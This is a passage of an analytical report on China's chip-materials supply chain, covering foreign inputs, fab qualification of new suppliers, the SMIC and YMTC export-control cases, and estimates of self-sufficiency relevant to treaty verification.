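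Experience probably contributed more to KFMI's success than cheap Chinese metal did. Materials make up more than 70% of the company's costs, and it still depends on a few suppliers of high-purity metal, some of them foreign. Its founder, Yao Lijun, had worked for the American target maker Honeywell, and the company recruited Japanese specialists. It then had two decades to improve products whose basic metals changed slowly.

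Yoke bought its experience instead, so one international precursor supplier is now Chinese-owned. But China has not shown that plants inside the country can make the full range of precursors. Patents should become less of an obstacle, at least for older molecules. Air Liquide applied for patents on hafnium and zirconium precursors of the CpHf family in 2006 and 2007, and patents normally last 20 years. Chinese suppliers will soon be freer to copy those molecules, but the copies will still have to pass a fab's tests.

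## What foreign inputs lie beneath materials counted as Chinese?

Many of the materials that Chinese companies sell to fabs contain foreign ingredients. Photoresist and polishing slurry depend on them most. Chinese wafer makers can now buy chip-grade silicon domestically, but they melt it in crucibles that often contain American quartz. Japanese companies also buy raw materials from China, including some ingredients for their photoresist.

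Some products sold by Chinese suppliers are entirely foreign. Hengkun, which makes KrF resist and coatings, also resells imported resist materials, precursors, gases and wet chemicals, according to the chip-industry news site Laoyaoba. Chinese fabs began approving its imported products in 2017, three years before it sold any of its own. A fab that buys a foreign coating through Hengkun pays a Chinese supplier, and the foreign manufacturer may not know exactly where the coating ends up.

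### Resins, monomers and acid generators

Resin makes up little of a resist's weight but typically 60–80% of its cost. The cost estimate comes from a 2021 reply to the Shanghai exchange by Huamao, a maker of car-safety parts that had invested in the resist company Xuzhou B&C.

A chemical company makes the resin by linking small molecules called monomers into long chains. In an ArF resin, one monomer carries the protective group that acid removes, and another may help the film stick to the wafer. Every batch must have the same mix of monomers and the same range of chain lengths, or the resist will dissolve at a different speed.

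Founder Securities finds that China still imports most of its resist ingredients, including resins, solvents and light-sensitive compounds, though it gives no percentage. It attributes this to the slow early growth of Chinese resist makers, which left ingredient suppliers with few customers at home. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the shortage of domestic ingredients should ease as companies such as Dinglong and Red Avenue sell more resist.

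Monomers are probably the smallest of China's problems with foreign inputs. Huamao said in 2021 that Xuzhou B&C had developed about 80% of the types of KrF and ArF monomer in use worldwide. Its main foreign competitors included the Japanese companies Osaka Organic Chemical, Tosoh and Hokko. Three other Chinese companies were developing monomers or starting to expand production. Osaka Organic is still investing in Japan, where it plans to build a 10 billion yen ($65 million) plant in Yamagata, according to BIS Research's *Osaka Organic Chemical to Invest ¥10 Billion in New Semiconductor Materials Facility* (2025).

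Dinglong wants to handle every step of resist production itself. Its annual report describes its new 300-tonne line as the first in China to do so, from making the small molecules to blending the finished resist. But Dinglong was still developing its own resins, monomers and acid generators in March 2026, so its current products may contain foreign ingredients.

Purification is difficult even for a company that can make the right molecule. *The research progress in purification of high-end photoresist materials for integrated circuits* (Dou, Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods, including membranes, ion exchange, adsorption and solvent extraction, and describes the traditional processes as slow and inefficient. Ion exchange also makes the solution acidic because it replaces metal ions with hydrogen ions, and the acid can strip the protective groups off the photoresist resin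 before the resist reaches a fab.

Resist makers also pass their products through filters with pores a few nanometres wide. The American companies Entegris and Pall are leading suppliers of these filters, and Entegris also sells the very clean containers used to ship resist. The Chinese company Cobetter, in Hangzhou, makes filters too, but a resist maker can't swap filters freely, because a new membrane can shed particles or absorb some of the resist's ingredients.

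### Silicon, crucibles and quartz plates

China makes most of the world's polysilicon, the raw material for silicon crystals, but nearly all of it goes into solar panels. Makers of chip wafers need a much purer grade, often with no more than one impurity atom per 100 billion silicon atoms. The established suppliers of that grade are Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan. When China imposed duties on American and South Korean solar polysilicon in 2014, it exempted chip-grade polysilicon, presumably because its wafer makers had no good alternative.

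Chinese wafer makers now have a domestic polysilicon supplier in Xinhua, which the solar company GCL and the Big Fund set up in 2015. Its polysilicon goes into wafers up to 300 mm in diameter, and its ten largest customers include Eswin, NSIG and TCL Zhonghuan, according to GMT8 Press' *The first IPO application of the Year of the Horse has arrived* (2026). That covers most of China's big wafer makers. But they could be using Xinhua's polysilicon mainly for test wafers and imported polysilicon for their best products.

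NSIG, China's second-largest maker of 300 mm wafers, told the Shanghai exchange in July that it had long-term contracts and a safety stock for a raw material that few companies supply, partly to protect itself against trade risks. The material is probably polysilicon, which can be stored for a long time. If so, NSIG still sees a possible embargo as a reason to stockpile it.

The quartz crucible that holds the molten silicon is a less obvious weakness. The silicon slowly dissolves the crucible wall, so impurities in the quartz can end up in the crystal. Tang (2025), in a Chinese broker's report on wafers, warns that impure crucibles can affect chip production. Much of the purest natural quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024. Crucible makers can also line the inside with synthetic silica. China has its own producers of high-purity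 quartz, including Pacific Quartz, and in April 2025 the government announced deposits in Henan and Xinjiang. To use these deposits, producers still have to remove the metals trapped inside the quartz grains.

A Chinese company that learns to coat high-end mask blanks may still have to buy the bare plates from Japan. The plates are made of synthetic quartz. Manufacturers burn a silicon compound in a flame to produce very pure silica, melt it into a block, then cut and polish it. Bubbles or slight variations in density would distort the light passing through the mask. Japan's Shin-Etsu, AGC and Tosoh are among the main suppliers. China's Feilihua also makes synthetic quartz, but it is better known for the larger plates used in display masks.

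### The particles in slurry

Anji sells about half of the slurry used in China, but most of the abrasive particles in its slurry come from other companies. In 2023, abrasive particles made up about 55% of the cost of making its slurries.

The particles need to be round, nearly uniform and free of metals. Fuso Chemical of Japan has about 35% of the world market for ultra-pure colloidal silica (silica particles suspended in water), and Merck of Germany has about 20%. Two leading Chinese producers together have less than 5%. The supply of ceria particles is even more concentrated, with five foreign companies providing about 98% and Resonac of Japan alone providing more than half.

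New slurry makers can struggle to buy the best particles at any price, because particle suppliers often develop them with an established slurry company and agree not to sell them to anyone else. Anji has responded by setting up a joint venture for silica and making some of its own ceria. It already sells slurries made with Chinese silica, but that silica is only a small part of the particles it uses.

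Dinglong has gone further, making the main ingredients for its polishing pads as well as silica, alumina and ceria particles for its slurries. Customers already buy slurries containing its alumina, and its copper slurries with homemade silica won their first orders in 2025. By March 2026, customers had nearly finished testing several slurries with its ceria, and Dinglong was building lines to make 50 tonnes of ceria and 30 tonnes of alumina a year. Its slurry business is smaller than Anji's but may be safer from an embargo, so localization should not be judged by market share alone.

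Another Chinese project would add 400 tonnes of ultra-pure abrasive a year in Ningbo, according to 浙江仁欣环科院's *宁波积硅电子材料有限公司年产400吨超高纯芯片抛光磨料项目环境影响报告书* (2024). If particles make up 5% of slurry by weight, that would supply five or six fabs that each start 20,000 wafers a month. The document is an environmental assessment, so it is evidence of a plan, not of production.

### What foreign suppliers buy from China

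Resist ingredients also flow from China to Japan. TrendForce reports that Xuzhou B&C became the only foreign supplier to the Japanese resist maker JSR in 2012. Huamao didn't name Xuzhou B&C's customers, but it said that the monomers the company didn't use itself went mainly to Japan and South Korea. In the first half of 2021, Xuzhou B&C earned 42 million yuan from monomers and only 4.4 million from finished resist. It sold ArF monomers as well as the easier KrF kind, and one customer spent 9 million yuan on ArF monomers alone.

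Some Japanese resist in Chinese fabs may therefore contain Chinese monomers. This suggests that China is weaker at making resins and blending them into resist than at making monomers. Supplying monomers also gives China some leverage over Japan, but probably not much, because Xuzhou B&C's monomer sales in 2020 were less than $9 million and Japanese resin makers also have domestic suppliers. Still, a resin maker takes 6 to 24 months to approve a new monomer supplier, so a sudden cut-off could disrupt the supply of particular resists.

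China has a stronger position in some minerals:

- **Fluorspar.** China mines about three-fifths of the world's supply. Chemical companies turn this ore into hydrofluoric acid, which is the starting point for etching gases and for the fluoropolymers that line chemical tanks. But China also imports fluorspar, notably from Mongolia.
- **Gallium.** China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium and has required export licences since August 2023. Gallium goes mainly into radio, power and laser chips. An AI processor is made of silicon, so a gallium ban would do little to stop a foreign fab from making one.
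- **Rare earths.** Ceria comes from cerium, a rare earth, and yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines from plasma. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for yttrium exports but not for cerium, which is abundant and also comes from mines in the United States and Australia.

The tungsten case, in which Japanese producers of tungsten hexafluoride lost their raw material, is the clearest evidence that China will use this kind of leverage. An embargo on chip materials could therefore hurt the countries that impose it, even where their companies dominate the finished product.

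### Can a verifier follow the ingredients?

When China replaces an imported material with a domestic one made from imported ingredients, foreign suppliers still have something to report. But the ingredients are usually harder to connect to a fab. These are rough annual needs for the example fab, which starts 20,000 7 nm wafers a month, assuming that half of the polysilicon, quartz and monomer goes to waste:

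| Finished material | Ingredient | Other uses of the ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tonnes of immersion resist | Less than 0.9 tonnes of resin, from about 1.7 tonnes of monomer | Few for the resin; related chemicals go into drugs |
| 31 tonnes of wafers | 60 tonnes of polysilicon | Solar panels, for lower grades |
| 1,440 tonnes of slurry | 70 tonnes of particles | Polishing bare wafers and glass |
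| 1.5 tonnes of mask blanks | 3 tonnes of synthetic quartz | Lenses, optical fibre, laboratory equipment |

Resist and slurry require much smaller quantities of inputs than of the finished materials. Wafers and blanks require larger quantities, because cutting and polishing waste so much material, but this doesn't make the inputs easier to trace. Sixty tonnes of polysilicon is negligible next to the more than one million tonnes that China's solar industry makes each year, so a verifier would have to rely on suppliers' purity records to separate the chip grade from the solar grade.

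World sales figures also show that the trade in resist ingredients is much smaller than the trade in resist. LP Information's *Global Photoresist Raw Materials Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) values the ingredients trade at $1.17 billion in 2025. That is about 18% of the $6.55 billion that the same firm's *Global Photoresist Electronic Chemical Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) gives for photoresist chemicals. The second figure is more than twice other estimates for chip resist, so it probably includes resist for displays and circuit boards.

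Xuzhou B&C makes monomers for ArF resists from adamantane, which drug companies also use. In 2020, after safety inspections and the pandemic had repeatedly stopped its old plant, the company earned more from drug ingredients than from resist monomers. A customs record of an adamantane compound could therefore lead to a drug factory instead of a fab.

Resin is more useful to a verifier than monomers, because finished ArF resin has few other uses. The supplier would know which resist maker bought it, though not necessarily which fab bought the resist. If a resist maker supplied both declared and undeclared fabs, the verifier would have to check its total resin purchases against its declared sales. Monomers have the advantage of being unstable and hard to store. Xuzhou B&C's customers ordered them month by month, so a stockpile would not replace deliveries for long.

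### Foreign-owned plants in China

A foreign company can also move production of the finished material to China. Nissan Chemical, which has nearly half the world market for anti-reflective coatings, plans to spend about 10 billion yen ($62 million) on a plant in Jiangsu. 凤凰网's *日产化学投100亿日元在中国建厂，2030年量产本土光刻材料* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says the plant should be mass-producing these coatings and other layers used with resist by 2030.

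Nissan Chemical has so far supplied China from Japan and South Korea, where it recently opened a third plant (The Worldfolio (2026)). A sales manager told Nikkei that the company increasingly feared losing its position to Chinese rivals. The company also expects that a plant in China would let it respond faster to changes in customers' orders. Localization is thus pushing a foreign supplier to move closer to Chinese fabs before Chinese products have replaced its own.

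In Jiangsu, the company expects to make only materials for older chips, because governments are scrutinising sales of advanced chip products to China more closely. This limit may matter less than it seems, since a fab could use a coating made for older chips on some of the coarser layers of advanced chips.

Other foreign companies already make chip materials in China. Besides the Japanese gas plants in Changshu and Xuancheng and the mask plant in Xiamen, Germany's BASF makes electronic-grade sulfuric acid in Jiaxing, and Merck has invested in a plant for deposition materials and gases in Zhangjiagang. South Korea's Dongjin Semichem makes chemicals for chips and displays in several Chinese cities. 凤凰网 reports that Sumitomo Bakelite and Panasonic are also expanding chip-materials production in China, but they are better known for packaging materials and circuit boards, which would reveal little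 about a fab.

As with the gas made in Changshu, customs records show at most the ingredients that a foreign-owned plant imports. The plant's managers may know more, including which fab placed each order and how often each fab orders. The foreign parent company can usually get this information, and its government could require the company to share what it has.

China could obstruct this, because its 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Records that the parent already keeps abroad would be easier to obtain. Nissan Chemical plans to coordinate the Jiangsu plant with its Japanese sites so that the plant does not hold all the key business information, including supply-chain information. The aim is evidently to protect trade secrets, and the information kept in Japan could be recipes and ingredient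 suppliers rather than customers' orders. A verifier would need the orders, so a treaty would ideally oblige China to let the company share them.

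## How long does it take a fab to change supplier, and what did YMTC and SMIC do?

A fab usually needs one to three years to bring an important material from a new supplier into volume production. SMIC and YMTC had both begun replacing foreign materials before the United States put them on the Entity List, SMIC in December 2020 and YMTC in December 2022. The listings disrupted their purchases of American machines much more than their supply of materials, because Japanese companies could keep selling them photoresist and wafers. But the fear of a wider cut-off gave both companies a reason to accept Chinese materials sooner.

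### From a sample to volume use

Qualification starts with chemical analysis. The fab's laboratory samples several batches of a new resist, measures their viscosity and their metal, particle and water content, and compares the results with the supplier's certificate. Engineers then coat bare test wafers with the resist, check that the film is even and count the particles left behind. These tests are quick and put no chips at risk.

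The fab next runs a short loop, which includes only the few steps around the one it wants to change. For a resist, it deposits the film underneath, then coats, exposes, develops and etches the wafer, and measures the lines under an electron microscope. Engineers vary the focus in one direction across the wafer and the exposure dose in the other. The combinations that print lines of acceptable width make up the process window. A resist with a narrow window can print good lines in a trial and fail a month later, when the machine has drifted slightly.

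The fab then tests the new resist on real chips. It splits a production lot, usually 25 wafers, between the new resist and the old one, keeps every other step the same, and then compares how many chips work in each group. A wafer can spend three months or more in the fab, so a supplier that fails has to wait another quarter for its next result.

A fab can detect a large drop in yield with one lot of wafers, but a small drop takes more. Suppose yield normally varies between wafers with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the fab needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3/δ)² wafers for each resist. That is about six wafers per resist for a five-point drop and 141 per resist for a one-point drop, or about eleven lots for both resists together in the one-point case.

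Chips that work at first can still fail early. In a common reliability test, the fab runs 77 chips from each of three lots at 125°C for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. If none of the 231 chips fails, the fab can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% would fail under those conditions, because with a 1% failure rate the chance of all 231 passing would be only about 10% (0.99²³¹ ≈ 0.1).

After that, the fab uses the new material on a small share of its wafers, often for one layer of one product, and raises the share as long as the batches stay consistent. It may also have to notify its customers. An industry standard calls for 90 days' notice of major process changes, and buyers of car chips often want to run their own tests.

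Chinese resist makers often report their progress in the fabs' terms: PRS for basic performance tests, STR for small trials, MSTR for larger trials and "release" for volume use. A company that announces a PRS pass is still a long way from regular sales. Even after release, a supplier has to deal with faults on the line and develop the next formula, according to Liao.

If everything worked the first time, a month of short loops, one full production run and the reliability test would take five or six months. In practice it takes much longer:

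| Material | Time | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| ArF resist, Nata | About 4 years | First customer test passed to annual revenue of 10 million yuan |
| KrF and immersion resist, Dinglong | About 4 years | Entering the business to repeat orders for mass production |
| Mask blanks, SK Enpulse | About 5 years | Starting the business to winning SK Hynix |
| Silane | 2–3 years | Approval by a fab |
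| Prime 300 mm wafers | 1–2 years | Starting with test wafers to volume sales |
| Masks for 40–28 nm chips | 18–24 months | Customer tests |
| Resist monomers | 6–24 months | Approval by a resin maker |

The longest periods include years of development, so they overstate how long the fab's own tests take. Most of the shorter ones are suppliers' or consultants' estimates of a normal case, and they leave out suppliers that never pass.

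The delays can also add up. If a Chinese resist maker replaces a Japanese monomer with a Chinese one, the resin maker first has to approve the monomer. The fab will then usually want to test the changed resist again, so the resist maker may have to repeat part of a qualification it has already passed.

### What is a cheaper resist worth?

The example fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and uses 2 ml of resist per coat for 35 immersion layers, or 70 ml per wafer. If the resist costs $1,000 a litre, 60% of the chips work, and the working chips on a wafer sell for $10,000 in total, the resist costs $70 per wafer, or 0.7% of the revenue from those chips.

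A Chinese supplier that offers a 30% discount saves the fab $21 per wafer. But each percentage point of yield is worth $10,000 / 60, or about $167. The yield loss that cancels out the discount is

d × c × y / V

where d is the discount, c the cost of resist per wafer, y the yield in points and V the value of the working chips. Here it comes to 0.13 points. Even free resist would not pay for a loss of half a point.

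In practice, a fab changes one layer at a time, which weakens the case for switching. The discount on one layer saves 60 cents per wafer, or $144,000 a year. If the fab tests the resist on 141 wafers and loses a tenth of their value, the trial costs $141,000, almost all of the first year's saving, not counting its engineers' pay. The fab also can't tell whether the discount on that layer is worth taking, because a yield loss far too small to measure would cancel it.

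The risk of an embargo could matter more to this fab than the discount. Three months without resist would cost it $600 million in sales. If an approved Chinese supplier could prevent that loss, even a 1% yearly chance of such a stoppage would make the supplier worth $6 million a year, compared with $5 million for the discount on all 35 layers.

Using a worse resist on every wafer would still be an expensive way to insure against a stoppage. A one-point yield loss would cost the fab $40 million a year, which is worth paying only if the yearly chance of a three-month stoppage is above about 7%. If the fab used the Chinese resist on a tenth of its wafers, the loss would be $4 million a year, and a 0.7% chance would justify it. This is one plausible explanation for orders like Dinglong's, which are large enough to keep a supplier approved but cover little of what a big fab uses.

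### Which fabs switch sooner?

In an established fab, a new resist that needs a slightly different exposure dose may print lines of a different width, but the etching recipe is set for the old width. The mask may also have to change, because mask makers distort its pattern to correct for how a particular resist prints. Liao describes the cost of these adjustments as a major barrier to replacing photoresist.

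A new fab that is developing a process can adopt Chinese materials more easily than an established fab, because it has fewer settled recipes. Its engineers are already running trial wafers, yields are still low, and a Chinese material can become part of the original recipe. But a company that builds a second fab for an existing process usually copies the first as closely as it can, including the materials. An undeclared fab would have good reason to do the same, since it could then skip most of the testing. It would need the same resists as the declared fab it copied, so the verifier would know which suppliers to ask.

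The memory boom has given fabs reasons both for and against changing supplier. YMTC's 2025 revenue works out to roughly 40,000 yuan ($5,600) for each wafer it could process, so losing 1% of its output would have cost about 400 yuan per wafer. Prices have risen steeply since then, so a lost chip now costs far more. But an idle machine also costs far more, and foreign suppliers have had trouble keeping up with demand. Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* quotes a supply-chain source who was "being pushed almost daily" and said that Shin-Etsu and Entegris were short of capacity.

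Fabs have changed suppliers fastest where the risk is lowest. Chinese wafer carriers, the sealed plastic boxes that hold wafers between steps, sold only in small numbers in 2025, but Jiemian reports that they should make up more than half of some customers' purchases in 2026. A dirty carrier can contaminate wafers, but a fab doesn't have to retune its exposure to use a new one. A shortage of carriers therefore leads fabs to switch suppliers much faster than a shortage of immersion resist would.

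### SMIC after December 2020

The Entity List rule required suppliers to get a licence before sending SMIC anything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary chemicals. The Commerce Department's default was to refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and it judged all other applications case by case. Few materials could meet the "uniquely required" test, because the acids, slurries and resists for a 7 nm chip generally have uses at older nodes too. SMIC said it expected no major short-term effect on its business but serious harm to its work at 10 nm and below.

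According to figures that a House committee released in 2021, the department at first approved more than nine in ten of the applications it decided from SMIC's suppliers, granting 188 licences between November 2020 and April 2021. The licences allowed sales of up to nearly $42 billion over several years. That is almost eleven times SMIC's 2020 revenue, so it can't represent actual orders. The total also combines machines with materials.

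In late 2023, after SMIC's 7 nm chips appeared in a Huawei phone that August, the US government suspended permission to supply SMIC South, the company's most advanced site. Reuters reported that Entegris, which supplies filters and materials, had been selling to the site under a licence and stopped. This is the clearest public case of the US cutting off materials to a Chinese fab that was already running. SMIC kept making 7 nm chips, so it must have had stocks, other suppliers or both.

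SMIC may also have had another way to get restricted goods. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes an automated overhead track that carries wafers between a listed SMIC fab and an unlisted neighbour. Its argument is about machines and is inferred from the buildings' layout, which doesn't prove what crosses the track. But a wafer could also go next door for a step that uses a restricted chemical. The easier this is, the less a listing forces a fab to find Chinese substitutes.

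SMIC's accounts do not break down its materials purchases by country. Its inventories more than doubled in the two years after the listing, while annual revenue rose from $3.9 billion to $7.3 billion. The inventory growth is consistent with some stockpiling, but inventories also include unfinished and unsold wafers.

SMIC was buying most of Anji's slurry by 2018 and had used Shanghai Sinyang's plating chemicals for years. In July 2020, five months before the US added SMIC to its Entity List, Anji, Shanghai Sinyang, the target maker KFMI and the wafer maker Zhonghuan helped finance SMIC's Shanghai share sale through a fund that SMIC's investment affiliate managed. By the time it was added to the list, SMIC already had working relationships with Chinese suppliers of slurry, plating chemicals, targets and wafers, but not with a Chinese supplier of immersion resist.

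### YMTC after December 2022

American suppliers began leaving YMTC two months before its listing. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to supply Chinese fabs that make flash memory with 128 or more layers, as YMTC did. Within days, KLA and Lam Research reportedly withdrew their engineers from YMTC's fab in Wuhan and stopped installing machines there. The December listing then extended the licence requirement to everything under US jurisdiction supplied to YMTC, whichever chips it was for.

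Lam's lost sales give some idea of the damage. Patel and colleagues quote its finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, describing a Chinese flash maker as "perhaps our largest customer". That customer's orders were strong in 2022 but had stopped in 2023. Bettinger did not name the company, but it was probably YMTC, the only large Chinese-owned flash maker.

State investors put about 49 billion yuan ($7 billion) of new capital into YMTC, which placed large orders with Chinese toolmakers. A widely repeated 2025 estimate is that 45% of YMTC's equipment is Chinese, about twice the share at other leading Chinese fabs. eefocus' *长江存储落子三期项目,扩产欲夺全球 NAND 15%份额,定价权在望* (2025) reports that YMTC could process nearly 130,000 wafers a month by September 2025 and was shipping chips with a total of 294 layers in two stacked blocks. YMTC had also set up a company with 20.7 billion yuan in registered capital for a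 third phase of its site.

These achievements depended on materials as well as machines, but they don't show where the materials came from. YMTC could still buy precursors, etching gas and KrF resist from Japanese companies. The direct evidence of Chinese materials at YMTC is scattered:

- Dinglong says that its polishing products are now in wide use in memory production, according to Jiemian. It is also based in Wuhan.
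- DIGITIMES reports YMTC's support for Dinglong's photoresist business. The terms are not public.
- A YMTC-backed investment firm owns a stake in Hengkun, and Yoke supplies YMTC with precursors.
- 证券时报's *长存控股科创板IPO获受理，参股、合作公司曝光！* links Grinm, whose tantalum targets unnamed flash makers use, to YMTC's parent.

Together these cover polishing, coatings, film precursors and metals, so YMTC is buying Chinese materials for several kinds of process step. They don't show what share of its purchases is Chinese, or whether that share has grown as fast as the share of Chinese tools.

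YMTC's parent company applied in August 2026 to list in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) puts the implied value of the company at up to 330 billion yuan, or about $49 billion. Its prospectus gives the first detailed picture of YMTC's finances since the listing by Washington. Nordqvist (2026), in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*, reports these figures:

| Billion yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
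|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 18.7 | 45.2 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Net profit or loss | –19.2 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 33.4 |

YMTC's loss exceeded its revenue in 2023, its first full year on the Entity List. But flash prices had collapsed, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Kioxia were also losing money on flash. Much of YMTC's recovery also came from higher prices. The accounts do rule out a lasting shortage of any essential material, since a fab that lacked one could not have sold this many chips.

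YMTC's prospectus lists trade restrictions and supply disruption among its risks. *长存控股闯关IPO* (周, 2026) counts external restrictions on the company's supply chain as one of three hurdles, along with heavy depreciation and the price cycle. YMTC plans to spend 20.8 billion of the 33 billion yuan it hopes to raise on upgrading production lines. Upgrades give Chinese materials suppliers an opening, because the fab has to retest many of its process steps anyway.

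### Did the listings cause the switch?

The timing suggests that they sped up a change already under way. On 17 December 2020, the day before SMIC's listing took effect, Nata announced that its ArF resist had passed a customer's test on one layer of a 50 nm flash chip. Dinglong's pad sales rose from about 80 million yuan in 2020 to 300 million in 2021. Because fabs take so long to approve a pad, much of the testing behind those sales must have happened before SMIC's listing, and all of it before YMTC's.

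YMTC had also started early. Nikkei Asia reported in 2021 that more than 800 people, some of them from YMTC's suppliers, had spent about two years tracing the origin of what the company bought and looking for Chinese or at least non-American alternatives. That would mean the work began in 2019, more than three years before the listing. By then Washington had already cut off Fujian Jinhua, another memory maker, and Huawei from American suppliers, so Chinese fabs that weren't listed could see what a listing could do.

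In the polishing and wafer markets, American materials did not clearly lose market share first, which they should have done if a listing were the main cause. Dinglong's pad sales after YMTC's listing fell and recovered with memory production, so they don't settle the question either.

The evidence that a listing caused the change is strong for tools, because Lam lost a major customer within months, which a gradual trend doesn't explain. For materials, a listing probably sped up purchases of products that were nearly ready, such as pads, slurries and targets. It could do little for immersion resist, because Chinese suppliers had almost nothing to sell in 2020 and both SMIC and YMTC could keep buying from Japan.

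### Fabs that adapt to the material

In July 2026, Founder Securities wrote that the market had opened to Chinese resist makers because the main fabs had become willing to adjust their processes to domestic resists and because new production lines were being built.

A fab can compensate for a weaker resist in several ways. It can raise the exposure dose, which smooths the edges of the lines but reduces how many wafers the machine can process an hour. It can change the baking temperature to limit how far the acid drifts, or thicken the carbon layer underneath so that a resist with poor etch resistance needs to withstand only a short etch. It can also correct the mask for the way the Chinese resist prints. All of these take time or money, and a fab that could freely choose Japanese resists would rarely bother.

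The broker names no fabs or layers, and it recommends shares in several of the companies that would benefit, including Dinglong, Red Avenue and Nata. Its claim is still credible because Dinglong's customers have reordered resist for mass production, which would be surprising if the fabs had insisted that the resist match the Japanese product in every respect.

In joint development, the fab runs a trial, shows the supplier where lines broke or merged, and tests a revised formula on the same layer, perhaps within weeks. Liao thinks memory fabs are especially good at teaching suppliers because they repeat one process on a very large scale and notice small changes in yield. Joint development requires the fab to reveal some of its process, which may be one reason fabs buy stakes in suppliers.

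Changing a material is harder when the fab is also changing its machines. A resist must suit the machine that coats and develops it, and 배 (2026), in *[中 거인의 공급망] ①PR 도포·현상 장비 '킹세미' 없으면 'YMTC'도 없다*, describes China as relying heavily on foreign suppliers for these machines too. The Chinese company Kingsemi is trying to replace those suppliers. If a fab introduced a Kingsemi machine and a Dinglong resist together and found more defects, it would have to test the machine with a familiar resist and the resist with a familiar machine to find the cause. YMTC is replacing its tools faster than other Chinese fabs, so it faces this problem more often.

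Once a fab has retuned a layer and paid for new masks to use a Chinese resist, the cost of switching again discourages it from leaving the Chinese supplier. Going back to a Japanese resist would require another round of tests, even if the Japanese product were better and all export controls had been lifted. The fab may keep the old recipe as a backup, but it probably wouldn't resume the regular orders that gave Japan sales records a treaty verifier could request.

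## How self-sufficient is China in chip materials, and when could imports end?

China's self-sufficiency rate, the share of its demand that domestic supply meets, ranges from about half for 300 mm wafers to around 1% for ArF photoresist. Chinese companies probably supply between a fifth and a third of the domestic market for fab materials by value. Fabs that make older chips might be able to do without imported materials in the early 2030s. The mid-2030s is a better guess for 7 nm chips, and there is no useful estimate yet for chips made with EUV.

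### The best recent estimates

The wafer estimate comes from David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein Research, in KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia report. One of the gas figures comes from 张立群 and 李祥高 (2025), *全球关键电子材料应用进展与我国未来发展方向*, a review of the whole field of electronic materials in a Chinese engineering journal. The hydrogen peroxide figure is Crystal Clear's own, repeated by 余 and 范 (2026) in *电子材料行业 2025 年报及 2026 年一季报综述*, the broker BOC International's review of suppliers' accounts.

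| Material | Chinese share | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | About 50% | 2025 | Bernstein, in KrASIA | Chinese demand met; number or value not stated |
| g-line and i-line resist | 20–25% | Quoted July 2026 | Industry association, in Founder Securities | Not defined |
| KrF resist | About 3% | Quoted July 2026 | Same | Not defined |
| ArF resist | Under 1% | Quoted July 2026 | Same | Not defined |
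| Photomasks | About 10%; 3% for high-end masks | 2026 | Guanshi | Probably only masks bought from outside suppliers |
| Specialty gases for chips | Under 25% | 2025 | Shenqitou | Chip fabs only |
| Specialty gases, all uses | Under 20% | 2025 | 张立群 and 李祥高 | What four foreign companies leave to everyone else |
| Polishing materials | At least 39% | 2025 | Dinglong | Revenue of Anji and Dinglong |
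| Hydrogen peroxide | Over 40% | 2025 | Crystal Clear, in 余 and 范 | One company's share |
| Phosphoric acid | About 70% | Before 2025 | Xingfu | One company's share |

There is no reliable figure for precursors, sputtering targets or mask blanks.

Company accounts allow a rough check on the total. 余 and 范 give 2025 sales for ten of the largest suppliers: NSIG, Eswin, KFMI, Anji, Yoke, PERIC, Dinglong, Crystal Clear, Huate and Red Avenue. Their sales of wafers, targets, precursors, gases, polishing materials, wet chemicals and chip resists totaled about 19.4 billion yuan ($2.7 billion). The Chinese market, including packaging materials, was worth $15.6 billion. If fab materials were 63% of that, as they are worldwide, they came to about 70 billion yuan, and the ten companies' sales equal 28% of that amount.

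The 28% figure includes exports, such as KFMI's targets for TSMC and the precursors that Yoke's subsidiary makes in South Korea, but leaves out Xingfu, Grinm, the mask makers and many smaller companies. If the ten companies sold a third of their output abroad, they supplied only about 19% of the Chinese market. Including the missing companies would raise that share.

### Photoresist: 1%, 10% or 40%?

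TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) cites higher figures from the Asian press. According to these reports, China made about 10% of the photoresist it used in 2024, and about 5% of the KrF resist, and aims to make 40% of its photoresist overall by 2026. In March 2026, TrendForce quoted another outlet that put China's self-sufficiency in KrF and ArF resist below 1%.

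The 10% figure covers every type of resist, so it does not contradict the association's figures. The 40% figure does contradict them, because they imply an overall rate for China of at most 25%, since an average can't be higher than its highest component. Accounting for KrF, which makes up about a third of Chinese resist sales, lowers that maximum to about 18%.

Sales figures also suggest a domestic share of about 10% for chip resist. 余 and 范 record 2025 chip resist sales of 269 million yuan for Red Avenue's subsidiary Kempur and 223 million for Crystal Clear. Together, these sales equal about a tenth of a market worth roughly 5 billion yuan. Crystal Clear's figure may include resist for other uses, but the total also leaves out smaller suppliers.

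China will almost certainly miss the 40% target. Chinese companies would have to sell about 2 billion yuan of chip resist this year to reach it. Red Avenue's semiconductor materials revenue grew by 60% in the first half, and if every Chinese resist maker had matched that growth, the national share would be about 15%. It is unclear who set the target, because TrendForce took it from Asia Times and names no ministry.

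The association's figure for ArF is probably slightly out of date. If ArF accounts for two-fifths of the market, 1% of the ArF market is about 20 million yuan, roughly what Nata sold last year. If Dinglong's repeat order for nearly 1,000 gallons were all immersion resist, it could be worth 27 million yuan at $1,000 a litre. China may therefore have passed 1% in 2026, but it would need many more such orders to reach even 5%.

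### Three rates from one set of purchases

Suppose a fab buys 1,000 litres of photoresist:

| Resist | Supplier | Litres | Price per litre | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
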